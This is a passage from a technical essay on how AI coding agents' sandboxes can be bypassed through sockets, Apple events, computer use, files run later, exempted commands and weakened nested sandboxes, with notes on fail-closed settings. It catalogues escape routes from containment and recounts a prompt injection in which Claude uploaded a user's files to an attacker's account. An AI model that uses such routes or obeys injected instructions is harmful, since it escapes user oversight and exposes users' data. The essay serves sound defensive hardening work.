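Flatpak, which distributes Linux desktop applications and runs them in sandboxes, filters this traffic. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, an application can by default send messages only to its own names, the bus itself and a group of services called portals. Developers can request access to more names. They can also request access to the entire bus, which turns off the filter. *Sandbox Permissions* calls this a security risk and tells developers to avoid it unless the application is a development tool.

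Access to a single service name can be just as broad. Larsson (2015), in *org.freedesktop.Flatpak.xml*, documents the service that Flatpak offers under the name org.freedesktop.Flatpak. Part of that service connects sandboxed applications to resources on the host. Under the same name, the service also starts any program the requester wants, outside any sandbox. Larsson writes that letting a sandboxed application contact this name "is a sandbox escape", acceptable only for trusted applications whose sandbox is not intended as a security boundary. All four premises hold in this case.

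This part of the service has a legitimate use. GNOME Builder, a programming environment available through Flatpak, can build other Flatpak applications, but it has to start those builds from outside its own sandbox. Flatpak is a convenient way to distribute such a tool with its libraries, but it does not contain the tool.

The mailing-list message *DBus filtering* compares the filter to a firewall. A firewall rule that allows a website by name actually allows the network address behind that name. Similarly, an application allowed to see a name on the bus can usually see the connection of the program that owns the name. Someone who wants to allow only the harmless part of a service may therefore allow the rest too.

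Larsson's documentation also describes a second Flatpak service, which manages applications for all users of the computer. It runs with higher privileges than the one that starts programs, but access to it is less alarming because it performs only a fixed set of tasks, such as installing or removing an application, and checks authorization through polkit (formerly PolicyKit) first. An agent's commands might pass that check, since they run under the user's account, so the more reliable protection is probably that the service won't run arbitrary programs.

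Portals are safer because many of them involve the user. When an application requests a file, for example, a portal shows the user a file chooser outside the sandbox. The portal can open many other files, but the application gets access only to the one the user picks.

Nobody has a complete list of the risky bus names. GNOME's *flatpak*, an issue report for the GNOME desktop's software installer, notes that other services on the bus might give an application access similar to what Flatpak's own service gives. People who know that an application can contact one of these services may still not know whether it can use that service to leave the sandbox.

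### Sockets that give less

An SSH agent is a background program that holds the private keys a developer uses to log in to servers and code-hosting sites. When a server requires proof of identity, the SSH agent signs a message with the key without revealing the key itself. A sandbox can forward the SSH agent's socket so that programs inside the sandbox can request signatures. This lets a coding agent fetch code from a private repository, for example.

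Docker's *Isolation layers*, part of the documentation for its current agent sandboxes, says that Docker forwards the SSH agent socket by default. Docker checks that the socket belongs to an SSH agent before forwarding it. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature.

If the user wants to protect the private key, the third premise fails, because the SSH agent won't reveal the key in response to any request. But the premises may all hold if the user wants to protect the accounts that the key opens. A bad command could then use the SSH agent to log in to any server that accepts the key, unless the sandbox's network policy blocks the connection. With access to a code-hosting site, the command might be able to change every repository that the developer can change.

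This is still a smaller risk than handing over the key, because a sandbox that loses the socket can no longer get signatures, while a thief can use a copied key from anywhere until its owner replaces it. Anthropic notes that the Claude Code sandbox can block the SSH agent's socket, and that Git connections over SSH on Linux may then need to read the key file. Blocking the socket can therefore increase the risk if the user responds by making the key readable, since the sandbox then has access to the key itself rather than only to signatures.

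The socket in Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely gives an agent even less access. In the guide's example, the agent runs in a container without any network interfaces or Linux capabilities. The container's file system is read-only except for two temporary directories, and the agent can read the project but not change it. It can reach the outside world only through a Unix socket connected to a proxy on the host. The proxy can limit which domains the agent reaches, log its traffic, and add credentials to requests so that the agent never sees them. For virtual machines, the guide recommends a similar arrangement, using a channel designed for communication between a virtual machine and its host.

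The proxy could connect to any server, but it checks each request, so the fourth premise fails. The guide mentions two limits to this protection. A proxy that only checks domains can't see what the agent sends inside an encrypted connection. If the agent has powerful credentials for an approved site, the user also needs to consider whether the site could act as a deputy by making other network requests or leaking data on the agent's behalf.

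The example makes the proxy's socket available read-only, yet the agent can still send requests through it. The read-only setting protects the socket file but doesn't restrict the messages sent through the socket. Making the Docker socket read-only would therefore not limit the requests an agent could send to the Docker daemon.

### How the deputy determines the risk

The proxy's socket and Docker's socket look almost the same in a container's configuration because each is a single line with a file path. Permissions of the same type can vary widely. For example, Flatpak uses the same option for all the services in the table, and only the service name changes.

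| Service behind the socket | What access allows | Flatpak's guidance |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Printing system | Sending print requests | Commonly used |
| Sound server | Playing sound, using the microphone | Can be sensitive in some situations |
| SSH agent | Signing with the user's keys | Rarely needed, except by programs such as Git clients |
| GPG agent | Operations with the user's encryption keys | Rarely needed, except by programs such as email clients |
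| User's message bus, unfiltered | Messages to any service on the bus | Avoid, except for development tools |

A general rule about sockets would get some of them wrong. Forbidding them all would block the filtering proxy, which makes an agent safer, and allowing them all would give the agent access to the Docker daemon. To judge a socket permission, a user has to find out which program is listening on that machine, what it can reach and what it checks. The file path isn't enough to tell, since the same path can lead to a daemon that runs as root on one computer and to a rootless one on another.

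### Docker's private engine

Docker has made it much safer for agents in its sandboxes to access a Docker daemon. In the early experimental version, the agent ran in a container, and users could give it the host's Docker socket. The other obvious solution was to run a second Docker daemon inside the container, but Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that this requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation.

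The redesign puts each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, with its own Docker engine. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* (2026) shows that this design was in place by early February 2026. The article contrasts it with the usual arrangement, in which anyone who can use the shared socket can see and control every container. Docker launched the product in April. It had written its own software to run the virtual machines because Firecracker, the best-known program for microVMs, does not run natively on macOS or Windows.

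Docker's current documentation describes the same basic design. When the agent builds an image or starts a container, the request goes to the engine in the agent's own virtual machine, and the agent cannot reach the host's daemon directly. The agent also has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, because Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it.

Like the host's daemon, a private Docker engine starts any container the agent requests, but it cannot use the host's files or control the host's containers. For a service as flexible as Docker, using a private engine is probably safer than filtering requests, because a filter has to recognize every request that could do harm. It also lets the agent use Docker more or less as a developer would.

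The design has a drawback, although Docker's April article says there is "no tradeoff". According to another post on Docker's blog, sandboxes do not share image components, so each one has to keep its own copies, and deleting a sandbox also deletes its images. The post calls this wasteful but worth it.

The April article also says that there is "no path back to the host", but Docker's current page on trust boundaries lists several connections, including the SSH agent's socket and any project directory that the user shares. Local MCP servers that the user has registered are another exception, because they run on the host and the agent can use their tools. If one of these servers starts a container, it uses the host's Docker daemon, so an agent that cannot contact the daemon directly may still be able to reach it through one of their tools. Docker advises users to treat local MCP servers as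 trusted parts of the host.

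## Control of other programs and of files they run

An agent can also gain authority beyond its sandbox without contacting a background service. On a Mac, it may be able to control ordinary applications, such as the file manager. On any system, it may be able to write a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, or use a command that the user has exempted from the sandbox by name.

### Apple events

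Apple explains that an Apple event is a message that specifies a target Mac program and describes an operation for it to perform. The operating system finds the target, delivers the message and returns any reply. For example, one application might use an Apple event to request an employee's details from a database program. People can also send Apple events with scripts in AppleScript, a language for automating Mac applications. macOS itself uses Apple events to launch applications and open documents.

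Many tools depend on Apple events. Simmons (2019) points out that Mac developers often use them without realizing it, because standard functions for opening a web page in the browser or a folder in the Finder (the Mac's file manager) send them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple events by default, so command-line tools that need a browser window for the user to log in can't open one.

The allowAppleEvents setting makes these tools work. Anthropic warns that it also "removes code-execution isolation", because sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox without any prompt to the user. A process that a command starts directly inherits the command's limits, but macOS starts these applications on the command's behalf. They therefore have the user's ordinary access, and the file and network rules that still apply to the command don't apply to them. This makes the setting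 a full-access permission, although its name refers only to a type of message.

Apple's sandbox for Mac applications, App Sandbox, also restricts these messages. According to Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements*, a sandboxed application cannot send Apple events to other applications unless its developer requests an exception. The preferred kind of exception covers only certain functions of a named application, such as composing messages in Apple Mail. Another kind covers the whole application if it doesn't divide up its functions this way.

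An exception that lets a sandboxed app control another application lets it do anything that application can be told to do. One developer wanted to add a button that would have Terminal, the Mac's command-line application, download a proposed code change. The developer had a good reason to use Terminal, since the app would then never have to handle the user's login keys. Apple's reviewers rejected the app. In the Apple developer forum thread *Alternatives to com.apple.security.temporary-exception.apple-events*, an Apple support engineer named Quinn called an exception for Terminal "tantamount to shipping a non-sandboxed app", because the app could tell Terminal to do whatever its own sandbox blocked.

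Quinn suggested letting users attach their own scripts to the app instead. Users would then decide what the scripts do, and the app would not need general control of Terminal. Claude Code's setting, by contrast, is a single switch with no list of permitted applications or functions.

### What the macOS consent prompt covers

macOS has a separate check on programs that control other programs. It belongs to a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which Apple introduced in its current form in 2018. As Apple's *Allow apps to automate and control other apps* describes, the user sees a dialog and chooses whether to allow the control, and can change the answer later in the privacy settings. Anthropic says this prompt still applies when a sandboxed command sends AppleScript commands to an application that is already running. It doesn't apply when the command launches an application,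 so it leaves the more serious effect of allowAppleEvents untouched.

Even where the prompt applies, the user is choosing whether to let one program control another, not whether to allow a particular action. Someone who agrees so that a tool can display a folder in the Finder has also agreed to other uses of the Finder. The consent also lasts. According to Mac OS X Automation, a website about automating Macs, an automation should not need the user again after an initial approval.

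A developer may also have given consent before they started using the agent. TCC traces a request back through the programs that called each other, then applies the settings of the application it treats as responsible. For example, commands run in Terminal use Terminal's privacy settings (The Eclectic Light Company, *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, 2025).

The Eclectic Light Company's *Mojave’s privacy protection, command tools, and scripts* (2018) had already raised the concern that once a user let one tool in Terminal use a class of protected data, macOS would not ask again about other tools there. Automation consent probably works similarly for an agent that runs in a terminal. If the developer once allowed the terminal to control an application for their own script, the agent's commands may be able to control it too, without a prompt. An organization that manages its employees' Macs can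 also approve this kind of control in advance. Before relying on the prompt, it is worth checking which applications the terminal may already control and revoking any permissions it doesn't need.

TCC protects some files from applications running outside the sandbox. The Eclectic Light Company lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, backups, and removable and network drives, but not the hidden directories where developer tools usually keep login keys. TCC offers little protection if the responsible application has Full Disk Access, a permission that people often grant to stop repeated problems with individual folders and then forget about.

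### Computer use

An agent can use Apple events only for operations that an application has made available to other programs. With computer use, the agent looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any application. This helps it test programs with graphical interfaces or work with programs that have no command-line version. On a Mac, the user must first grant the Screen Recording permission, so the agent can see the screen, and the Accessibility permission, so it can click and type.

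The sandbox for shell commands does not contain computer use. Anthropic explains that computer use runs on the user's actual desktop, and OpenAI says that Codex's permission profiles don't govern it. Each application the agent can operate becomes a deputy. Most applications have no reason to check whether a click came from the user or from an agent, so the fourth premise of the argument about deputies usually holds. Through a browser, the agent can also reach the user's online accounts. OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's own.

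Both companies mainly rely on approval of individual applications. Claude Code asks the first time it needs an application in a session, and the approval ends with the session. Codex also asks, but lets the user choose to always allow an application. The two products treat the most powerful applications differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Terminals | Clicking only, with a warning that approval is equivalent to shell access | Not available |
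| Code editors | Same as terminals | OpenAI describes no special rule |
| File manager | Warning that it can read or write any file | OpenAI describes no special rule |
| System settings | Warning that it can change them | Cannot approve security or privacy prompts, or authenticate as an administrator |
| Browsers | Viewing only | Available with approval |

Claude Code's warnings are useful because they describe what an agent could do with control of an application. A user in a hurry who saw only the name "Terminal" might approve it without thinking about that. But the user can still approve it despite the warning, so Codex's exclusion of terminals is more dependable. OpenAI says it excludes them because automating them could bypass Codex's security policies. Anthropic puts code editors in the same category as terminals, which seems right, since many editors have a terminal built in.

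Codex cannot approve the system's privacy prompts. An agent that could click "Allow" in them could grant itself permissions without the user's consent.

Other safeguards depend on the user watching. While it works, Claude Code hides applications that the user hasn't approved, and pressing Escape stops it. OpenAI advises giving Codex one application at a time, closing sensitive ones, and staying present for anything that involves accounts or payments. It also notes that changes made through a desktop application may not appear in Codex's review pane until the application saves them to disk. None of these measures is a containment boundary. A user who wants one could give the agent a desktop inside a virtual machine, with only the applications and accounts that the task needs.

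According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the feature is in beta in the Claude desktop app on macOS and Windows. It is therefore available to office workers as well as developers, and office workers are probably less likely to know what access a terminal gives.

### Files that other programs run later

An agent can also make a request indirectly, by writing a file that another program later runs. OpenAI therefore advises caution about letting Codex change scripts, build steps, startup files or directories that several people share, since whoever runs those files later may do so outside the sandbox. Several kinds of file deserve particular care:

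- **Shell startup files.** The shell runs these when the user opens a terminal, with all of the user's access.
- **Program directories.** When someone types a command, the shell searches a list of directories for a program with that name. Anyone who can write to one of these directories may be able to change what a familiar command does.
- **Repository hooks.** Git runs these scripts automatically but doesn't normally track them as part of the project, so they don't appear when a developer reviews the project's changes.
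- **Editor settings.** These can define tasks for the editor to run.
- **The agent's own configuration.** This determines what the agent may do in later sessions. In Claude Code, it can also name hooks and MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox.

In all these cases, the program that runs the file is behaving normally. A shell, for example, runs its startup file whether the user or an agent wrote it. The problem is harder to notice because the file may run long after the agent's session has ended.

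Claude Code treats many of these files as protected paths, which are read-only for sandboxed commands. Anthropic says that no rule allowing writes can override this protection. Users can remove it only by turning off file isolation altogether. This strictness makes sense because a user who allows writes to a directory is usually thinking of its project files and may forget that it also contains hooks and settings.

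If a link appears at a protected settings path during a session, the sandbox also protects the file it points to, starting with the next command. If a protected file doesn't exist yet, the sandbox on Linux temporarily puts an empty, read-only file in its place so that a command can't create it.

Protecting files sometimes disrupts ordinary work. For example, merging two versions of a project fails if Git has to replace a protected file. Anthropic suggests approving a rerun outside the sandbox or running the Git command in another terminal. The user then has to judge whether the merge is safe.

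#### How other agents protect files

Other agents have similar lists, but the lists differ in what they cover and whether the user can override them. Cursor protects Claude Code's settings files as well as its own, which is sensible because many developers use more than one agent in the same project. *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, from the data platform company Snowflake, describes a coding agent that always protects the startup files in the user's home directory.

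| Agent | Main protected files | Can the user lift the protection? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Agent settings, skills and commands; editor settings; Git hooks and configuration; startup files in the working directory | Only by turning off file isolation |
| Codex | The project's whole Git directory and its agent directories | A custom profile can override it, at least for Codex's own directory |
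| Cursor | Settings for Cursor, Claude Code and the editor; Git hooks and configuration | Not through the sandbox configuration file |
| Zed | All Git metadata | Not while the command is sandboxed |
| Cortex Code | Startup files in the home directory, Git hooks, SSH configuration | Not through configuration |

The main difference is in how they treat the Git directory. Claude Code and Cursor protect its hooks and configuration but leave most of the rest writable, so an agent can make commits inside the sandbox. Codex and Zed protect the whole directory. Zed explains that an agent with write access to it could write hooks that run outside the sandbox, and even permission to write everywhere else does not include it. Protecting the whole directory is safer because it doesn't depend on the maker having identified every dangerous file. But an agent then has to leave the sandbox to make a commit,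 which is one of the most common things coding agents do.

The agents also differ in how they treat files that contain instructions rather than settings. Cursor leaves its directories for rules, commands and skills writable, whereas Claude Code protects its directories for skills and commands. Developers often want an agent to write such files, but if the agent has followed a prompt injection, anything it saves there could influence a later session.

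Claude Code protects startup files only in the working directory, so users need to be careful when they allow writes to other directories. Anthropic warns against allowing writes to program directories, system configuration directories and shell startup files.

Users who care only about where commands connect can also turn off Claude Code's file isolation and keep its network limits. Anthropic says to do this only for work they trust not to expand its own access. If commands run without prompts, one of them could change a startup file, a program or Claude Code's settings and so give a later command more access. Locking the list of network domains reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

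#### Ordinary project files

Protected paths cannot solve the whole problem, because a coding agent's job is to write code that other people will run. A build file can start a program just as a Git hook can, but an agent that couldn't edit build files would be much less useful.

The main safeguard for these files is review. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that Docker's agent sandboxes share the project directory with the host by default, so the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. The virtual machine around the agent doesn't protect the host if the developer then builds the project there. Docker advises reviewing the changes before trusting them, like a pull request (a proposed change to a project) from an untrusted contributor.

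Review works best for files that people would normally look at, while protected paths cover files that run automatically or don't appear among the changes, so it is better to use both. A reviewer may still miss one bad line in a build file, because agents can change a lot of code quickly. Building and testing the project inside a sandbox first would limit the damage.

### Commands exempted from the sandbox

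Users can exempt other tools from Claude Code's sandbox the same way they exempt Docker, but Anthropic recommends this only for tools they trust with full access. If a tool needs just one more directory or server, it is better to allow access to that and keep the tool in the sandbox.

An exemption covers everything the tool can do, not just the task that made it necessary. For example, GitHub's command-line tool may fail on a Mac because it cannot verify secure connections inside the sandbox. Exempting it fixes this, but the tool then runs with the user's full access and saved credentials, so the agent may gain access to the user's GitHub account as well as the local machine. Exempting Git's network commands also lets them connect to any server, including those outside the list of allowed domains.

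Exempting an interpreter, such as Python or a shell, is close to turning the sandbox off, because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given and an agent can write a script for nearly any task. An exemption based on the interpreter's name covers a script that deletes the user's files as well as one that formats a table.

Many tools that aren't interpreters, such as Docker Compose, also take their instructions from files. Anthropic warns that if an exemption covers an interpreter, a script in the working directory, or a tool that acts on a file there, Claude can write the file and then run it outside the sandbox. Users can exempt the Mac's command for opening files and applications instead of allowing all Apple events, but this carries the same risk because the command can open any application, including one that Claude wrote.

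Claude Code's permission rules may let the user refuse an exempted command, but this is limited protection because the user is approving the command, and the danger may be in the file it runs. That file could change between approvals. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user exempts a single script that connects to a database and adds a rule that requires approval for each run. Anthropic tells the user to review the script at every prompt, since Claude can edit it. Keeping the script where the agent cannot edit it would be more reliable, provided that the agent also cannot edit any files the script loads.

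Claude Code runs a command exempted from the sandbox without asking if an ordinary permission rule already approves it. Such a rule also approves rerunning a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid prompts for sandboxed commands may therefore have unintentionally allowed them to run outside the sandbox too. Users can disable these reruns or add a rule that requires approval for each one.

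OpenAI's *Rules* describes Codex rules that match the beginning of a command and allow it, ask the user, or block it. An "allow" rule both skips the prompt and runs the command outside the sandbox. Rules that don't specify a decision default to "allow". If several rules match, the strictest one applies. Cursor has described a similar allowlist, whose commands skip the sandbox and run immediately.

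Both Claude Code and Codex have checks meant to stop other commands from using an exemption. In Claude Code, every command in a line has to match an exemption before the line can run outside the sandbox, and lines that use some shell features always stay inside. Codex splits simple lines into separate commands and checks each one, so permission for a harmless command doesn't extend to a destructive one on the same line. It applies the rules to more complicated lines as a whole. These checks make the matching more accurate, but they don't restrict what an exempted tool does once it runs.

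The most practical safeguard is to exempt as little of a tool as possible. OpenAI's example rule covers only viewing pull requests with GitHub's tool, and it requires the user's approval each time. A rule that matched only the tool's name would also cover merging pull requests. Codex sometimes suggests a rule when it requests permission to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI advises users to check the rule carefully before accepting it.

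## Sandboxes weakened to run inside containers

Developers sometimes run a coding agent in a container and keep the agent's own sandbox on, so that each command has tighter limits than the container alone imposes. On Linux, the inner sandbox often fails to start because it depends on kernel features that containers usually block. The developer then has to weaken the inner sandbox, loosen the container's restrictions, or run commands without the inner sandbox.

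### Why the inner sandbox fails

Bubblewrap limits a command by placing it in namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes a private view of one kind of resource. For example, a mount namespace has its own arrangement of directories, and a process namespace has its own list of running programs. Container software also relies heavily on namespaces.

Creating most kinds of namespace requires a privilege that ordinary programs lack. They can get it by first creating a user namespace, where they count as root but don't have root's power over the rest of the machine. This also gives them access to parts of the kernel that previously only root could use, and bugs in those parts can be serious, so many systems restrict user namespaces. Ubuntu has blocked bubblewrap from creating them by default since version 24.04, even outside a container. Anthropic recommends a security profile that lifts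 the restriction for bubblewrap but not for the commands it runs.

Codex can have the same problem. The OpenClaw project, whose open-source AI agent can run Codex inside a Docker container, warns that on Ubuntu, Codex needs to create user namespaces in that container. If it can't, it may fail before the shell starts.

If the container does allow new namespaces, bubblewrap may still fail when it mounts /proc, the directory where Linux programs look up running processes. A sandbox normally mounts a new /proc that shows only the processes inside it. In an unprivileged container, meaning one without special powers over its host, the kernel blocks this mount because it would reveal parts of /proc that the container software hides. Every sandboxed command then fails with an error.

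### What the weaker setting changes

Claude Code has a setting for this situation, enableWeakerNestedSandbox, which is off by default. When it is on, the sandbox reuses the container's existing /proc, so sandboxed commands can see information about other processes in the container that a fresh /proc would hide. This typically includes the command lines that started those processes, which sometimes contain passwords.

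Anthropic's *settings reference* mentions only this change and says that it reduces security. Anthropic's guide to the sandbox says that the option "considerably weakens security" but doesn't explain what else is lost. The limits on files and network access apparently remain, but it is safer to rely on the guide's stronger warning. Both documents say to use the setting only if the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

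The setting makes the user rely more on the container, and how much that matters depends on the container. Unlike access to the Docker socket, it isn't a full-access permission, because it doesn't give the agent a new deputy.

A newer setting, allowNestedUserNamespaces, is for programs such as the Chromium browser that create their own sandbox, which they can't do inside Claude Code's. The setting lets every sandboxed command create user namespaces, whereas the Ubuntu profile gives that ability only to bubblewrap. Anthropic warns that the setting turns off a security boundary and that users shouldn't then rely on any of the sandbox's restrictions to stop a malicious command. By that description it is a full-access permission, though someone who just wants a browser test to work may not realize this from the name. Claude Code ignores the setting if it comes from a project's own files, which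 is a sensible precaution.

### The same setting in two containers

Suppose an agent runs in an unprivileged container that holds a copy of the project. The container has no access to the host's directories or sockets and no valuable credentials, and a firewall limits it to a few servers. Once the user turns on enableWeakerNestedSandbox, a bad command can learn about other processes in the container. If the inner sandbox failed completely, the command could damage the copy of the project and send its contents to the permitted servers. It would still need a flaw in the kernel or the container software to reach the host, so this setup meets Anthropic's condition.

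The same settings file is riskier in a container started in Docker's privileged mode. This mode gives the container every Linux capability and access to the host's devices, and it turns off most of the restrictions that Docker normally applies. Root in such a container is roughly equivalent to root on the host. Running the agent under an ordinary account helps if that account can't become root. But the container no longer provides much isolation, so the weakened inner sandbox is the main barrier between the agent and the host.

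An unprivileged container can also fail the condition if someone gives it access to host resources. Sharing the developer's home directory with write access leaves the developer's files unprotected, and sharing the host's Docker socket exposes the entire host.

Privileged mode and the weaker setting are two ways to fix the same error. Bubblewrap can usually mount a fresh /proc in a privileged container, so the weaker setting isn't needed there. A developer who tries one fix after another may end up with both, which is much less secure than either the weaker setting in a closed container or the full sandbox.

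### Why the condition is hard to check

A single true-or-false value in Claude Code's settings turns on the weaker sandbox. Whether that is safe depends on the configuration of whatever starts the container, such as a Docker Compose file, a Kubernetes cluster or an automated build service. Another team may maintain that configuration, and it can change without anyone opening Claude Code's settings.

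NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*, which covers the company's NemoClaw agent sandbox, notes that the file defining a container's image cannot enforce the removal of Linux capabilities. Their removal depends on how someone starts the container, so the same image can be well isolated on one machine and privileged on another.

The setting can also take effect outside a container. A team that always works in a container might turn it on in the project settings file in their shared repository. Someone who then runs Claude Code on the project directly on a Linux laptop would get the weaker sandbox with no container around it, and commands could presumably see information about the laptop's other processes. Organizations can prevent this by using their central settings to require the sandbox and make Claude Code ignore any project settings that loosen it.

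For any container, Anthropic advises checking which shared directories are writable, which credentials are reachable and what the network policy allows. It is also worth checking whether the container is privileged and which host sockets it can use.

Software can check for some of this. NVIDIA's NemoClaw has an option to start its agent only if it can verify that the agent's processes lack the dangerous Linux capabilities. The option is off by default because many systems, including Docker Desktop and many cloud virtual machines, can't remove those capabilities. The check is useful but narrow, and wouldn't detect a shared home directory, for example.

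### When commands run with no sandbox

If a container image doesn't include bubblewrap, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. It used to do this silently. Anthropic added a visible startup warning on March 17, 2026, as a security fix, and eight days later added failIfUnavailable, a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead of running commands unsandboxed. The setting matters most in automated builds, where nobody may be reading the warnings. It also prevents Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where its sandbox isn't available.

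The `failIfUnavailable` setting probably doesn't catch cases where bubblewrap is installed but can't work in the container. The startup check looks for missing packages, but this problem appears only when a command runs.

Each failed command can then lead to an unsandboxed retry. Who decides on it depends on the permission mode:

- In manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed.
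- In auto mode, a classifier reviews the command.
- In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry runs without asking.
- In the mode that refuses anything not already approved, Claude Code denies the retry.

If bubblewrap can't start, every sandboxed command fails, so a user in manual mode may get the same permission request repeatedly. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and that auto mode's classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions. Neither figure is specific to retries, but both suggest that approval is a weak substitute for a working sandbox.

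Turning off allowUnsandboxedCommands makes Claude Code ignore these requests. It doesn't affect commands that the user has exempted from the sandbox, and it doesn't help if the sandbox is missing, so Anthropic recommends using it together with failIfUnavailable. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn retries back on even if the user's own settings had turned them off. If both protections are on and bubblewrap can't start, sandboxed commands fail. The user then has to fix the container or choose the weaker setting, which seems better than running everything unsandboxed without having decided to.

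A sandbox can also start with a part missing. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic restored the blocking of Unix sockets by including the filter that does it in all its Linux builds. Before then, a user could have had working limits on files and network access while Unix sockets were open. The filter is still officially optional, so the failIfUnavailable setting probably doesn't require it, and Linux users should check for it in Claude Code's sandbox panel.

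### When one layer has to do the work of two

File limits and network limits protect each other, so weakening one makes the sandbox depend more on the other. Claude Code has let users turn off file isolation separately since version 2.1.216, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026) dates to July 20. Turning it off lets commands edit files that later run outside the sandbox. It also disables rules that block commands from reading credential files, although rules that remove secrets from environment variables still apply. Someone who turns off file isolation to fix a build may therefore expose a cloud key they had hidden.

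By default, sandboxed commands still run without prompts when file isolation is off, so only the list of allowed domains protects the key.

In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, Claude Code also lets commands contact hosts that aren't on its list of allowed domains, unless the user has turned on strictAllowlist or the organization has locked the list. A user who only wanted fewer interruptions may not expect this mode to open up the network. Replacing Claude Code's proxy has a similar effect, because the list doesn't apply to traffic through the replacement. An organization might do this to inspect traffic more closely, but it then has to set up its own filtering.

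Bugs can have the same result. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the package Anthropic uses to build Claude Code's sandbox. The package didn't properly enforce network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. Someone who wants to block all network access would naturally leave that list empty, so users who chose the strictest policy may have had the least protection. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

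These are the main settings that make Claude Code fail closed:

| Problem | Default behavior | Safer setting | What it doesn't cover |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A required sandbox component is missing | Warns, then runs commands unsandboxed | failIfUnavailable on | Probably the optional socket filter |
| A command fails in the sandbox | May retry it outside | allowUnsandboxedCommands off | Exempted commands |
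| A user turns off file isolation | Allows it | File restrictions in the organization's central settings, which reserve the switch for administrators | Directories that users make writable |
| A command contacts an unlisted host | Depends on the permission mode | strictAllowlist on | Hosts already on the list, and tools outside the sandbox |

Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail unless the user has made that directory writable. Claude has to create the file because commands that users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

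### Which boundary to trust

One view is that an operating-system sandbox reduces risk but shouldn't be the only protection against a determined attacker. Anthropic calls its command sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". It is still worth having because it is easy to set up and lets developers keep using their normal tools. It also reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. *Sandbox Backends*, the documentation for a small project that runs Claude Code in several kinds of sandbox, recommends bubblewrap for everyday work and a virtual machine for untrusted workloads.

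The alternative is to rely on a strong outer boundary and treat any isolation inside it as extra protection. Docker (2026) took this approach with the microVMs it announced for running coding agents unsupervised. In the first version of Claude Cowork, two of the six isolation mechanisms ran outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would have held even if the agent had become root inside the machine. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal. Some products apply the same idea without a full virtual machine. According to Pluto Security's *inside claude managed agents*, Anthropic's hosted agents ran as root with seccomp disabled in April 2026, because the design relied on gVisor as the boundary.

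There is a convincing case for putting a strong outer boundary around an agent that works unattended, because the user doesn't have to get every inner setting right and a mistake inside is much less likely to affect the host. A virtual machine also largely avoids the nesting problem because it has its own kernel. Bubblewrap can usually create namespaces and mount a fresh /proc there as it would on any Linux computer, although recent versions of Ubuntu still need the security profile.

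These designs differ in more than the strength of the barrier. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended work, but it accepts its separate sandbox runtime for that purpose, even though both use the same operating-system mechanisms. The runtime encloses the whole agent, so a careless approval can't let a command run outside it. The runtime is also stricter about its configuration. If its settings file is missing, it blocks network access and allows writes to only a few directories, and if the file is invalid, it won't start.

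A virtual machine also can't protect what the user deliberately shares with it. In one case Anthropic describes, a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but Cowork has to contact Anthropic, so the network policy allowed the upload.

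Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own token. The proxy had to be inside because Anthropic's servers couldn't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. So an inner layer can stop attacks that the outer boundary can't recognize, and it can protect secrets that have to be kept inside that boundary. In the hosted agents that Pluto Security examined, for example, any process in the sandbox could read a token containing details about the customer's organization.

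Sharing less with the virtual machine also helps. In one Docker mode, the agent can read the developer's repository but edits a private copy, so a bad edit doesn't immediately affect the host's files.

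## Finding such permissions by analysis

Few people will check by hand which program serves each socket, which account it runs under and which version of the agent is installed, so it would help if software could read a configuration and report the authority it grants. Computer scientists have known since 1976 that no program can do this for every possible system, but a fairly simple one can do it for many of the permissions that matter to an agent's sandbox, if it has accurate facts about the deputies.

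### Why no method works for every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system by an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects also count as objects, so one program can have rights over another.

A finite list of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are in certain cells and then performs a fixed series of operations. An operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A command leaks a right *r* if it adds *r* to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for *r* if no sequence of commands can leak *r*.

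Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given starting matrix and list of commands are safe for a given right. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in it becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Each move of the machine becomes a command. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a Turing machine will do so.

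The model can also represent a deputy. In one of the paper's examples, a program with an "indirect" right over a second program can read whatever the second program can read. The command for this grants the read right and immediately deletes it. This still counts as a leak, because in a real system the data would pass between those two steps.

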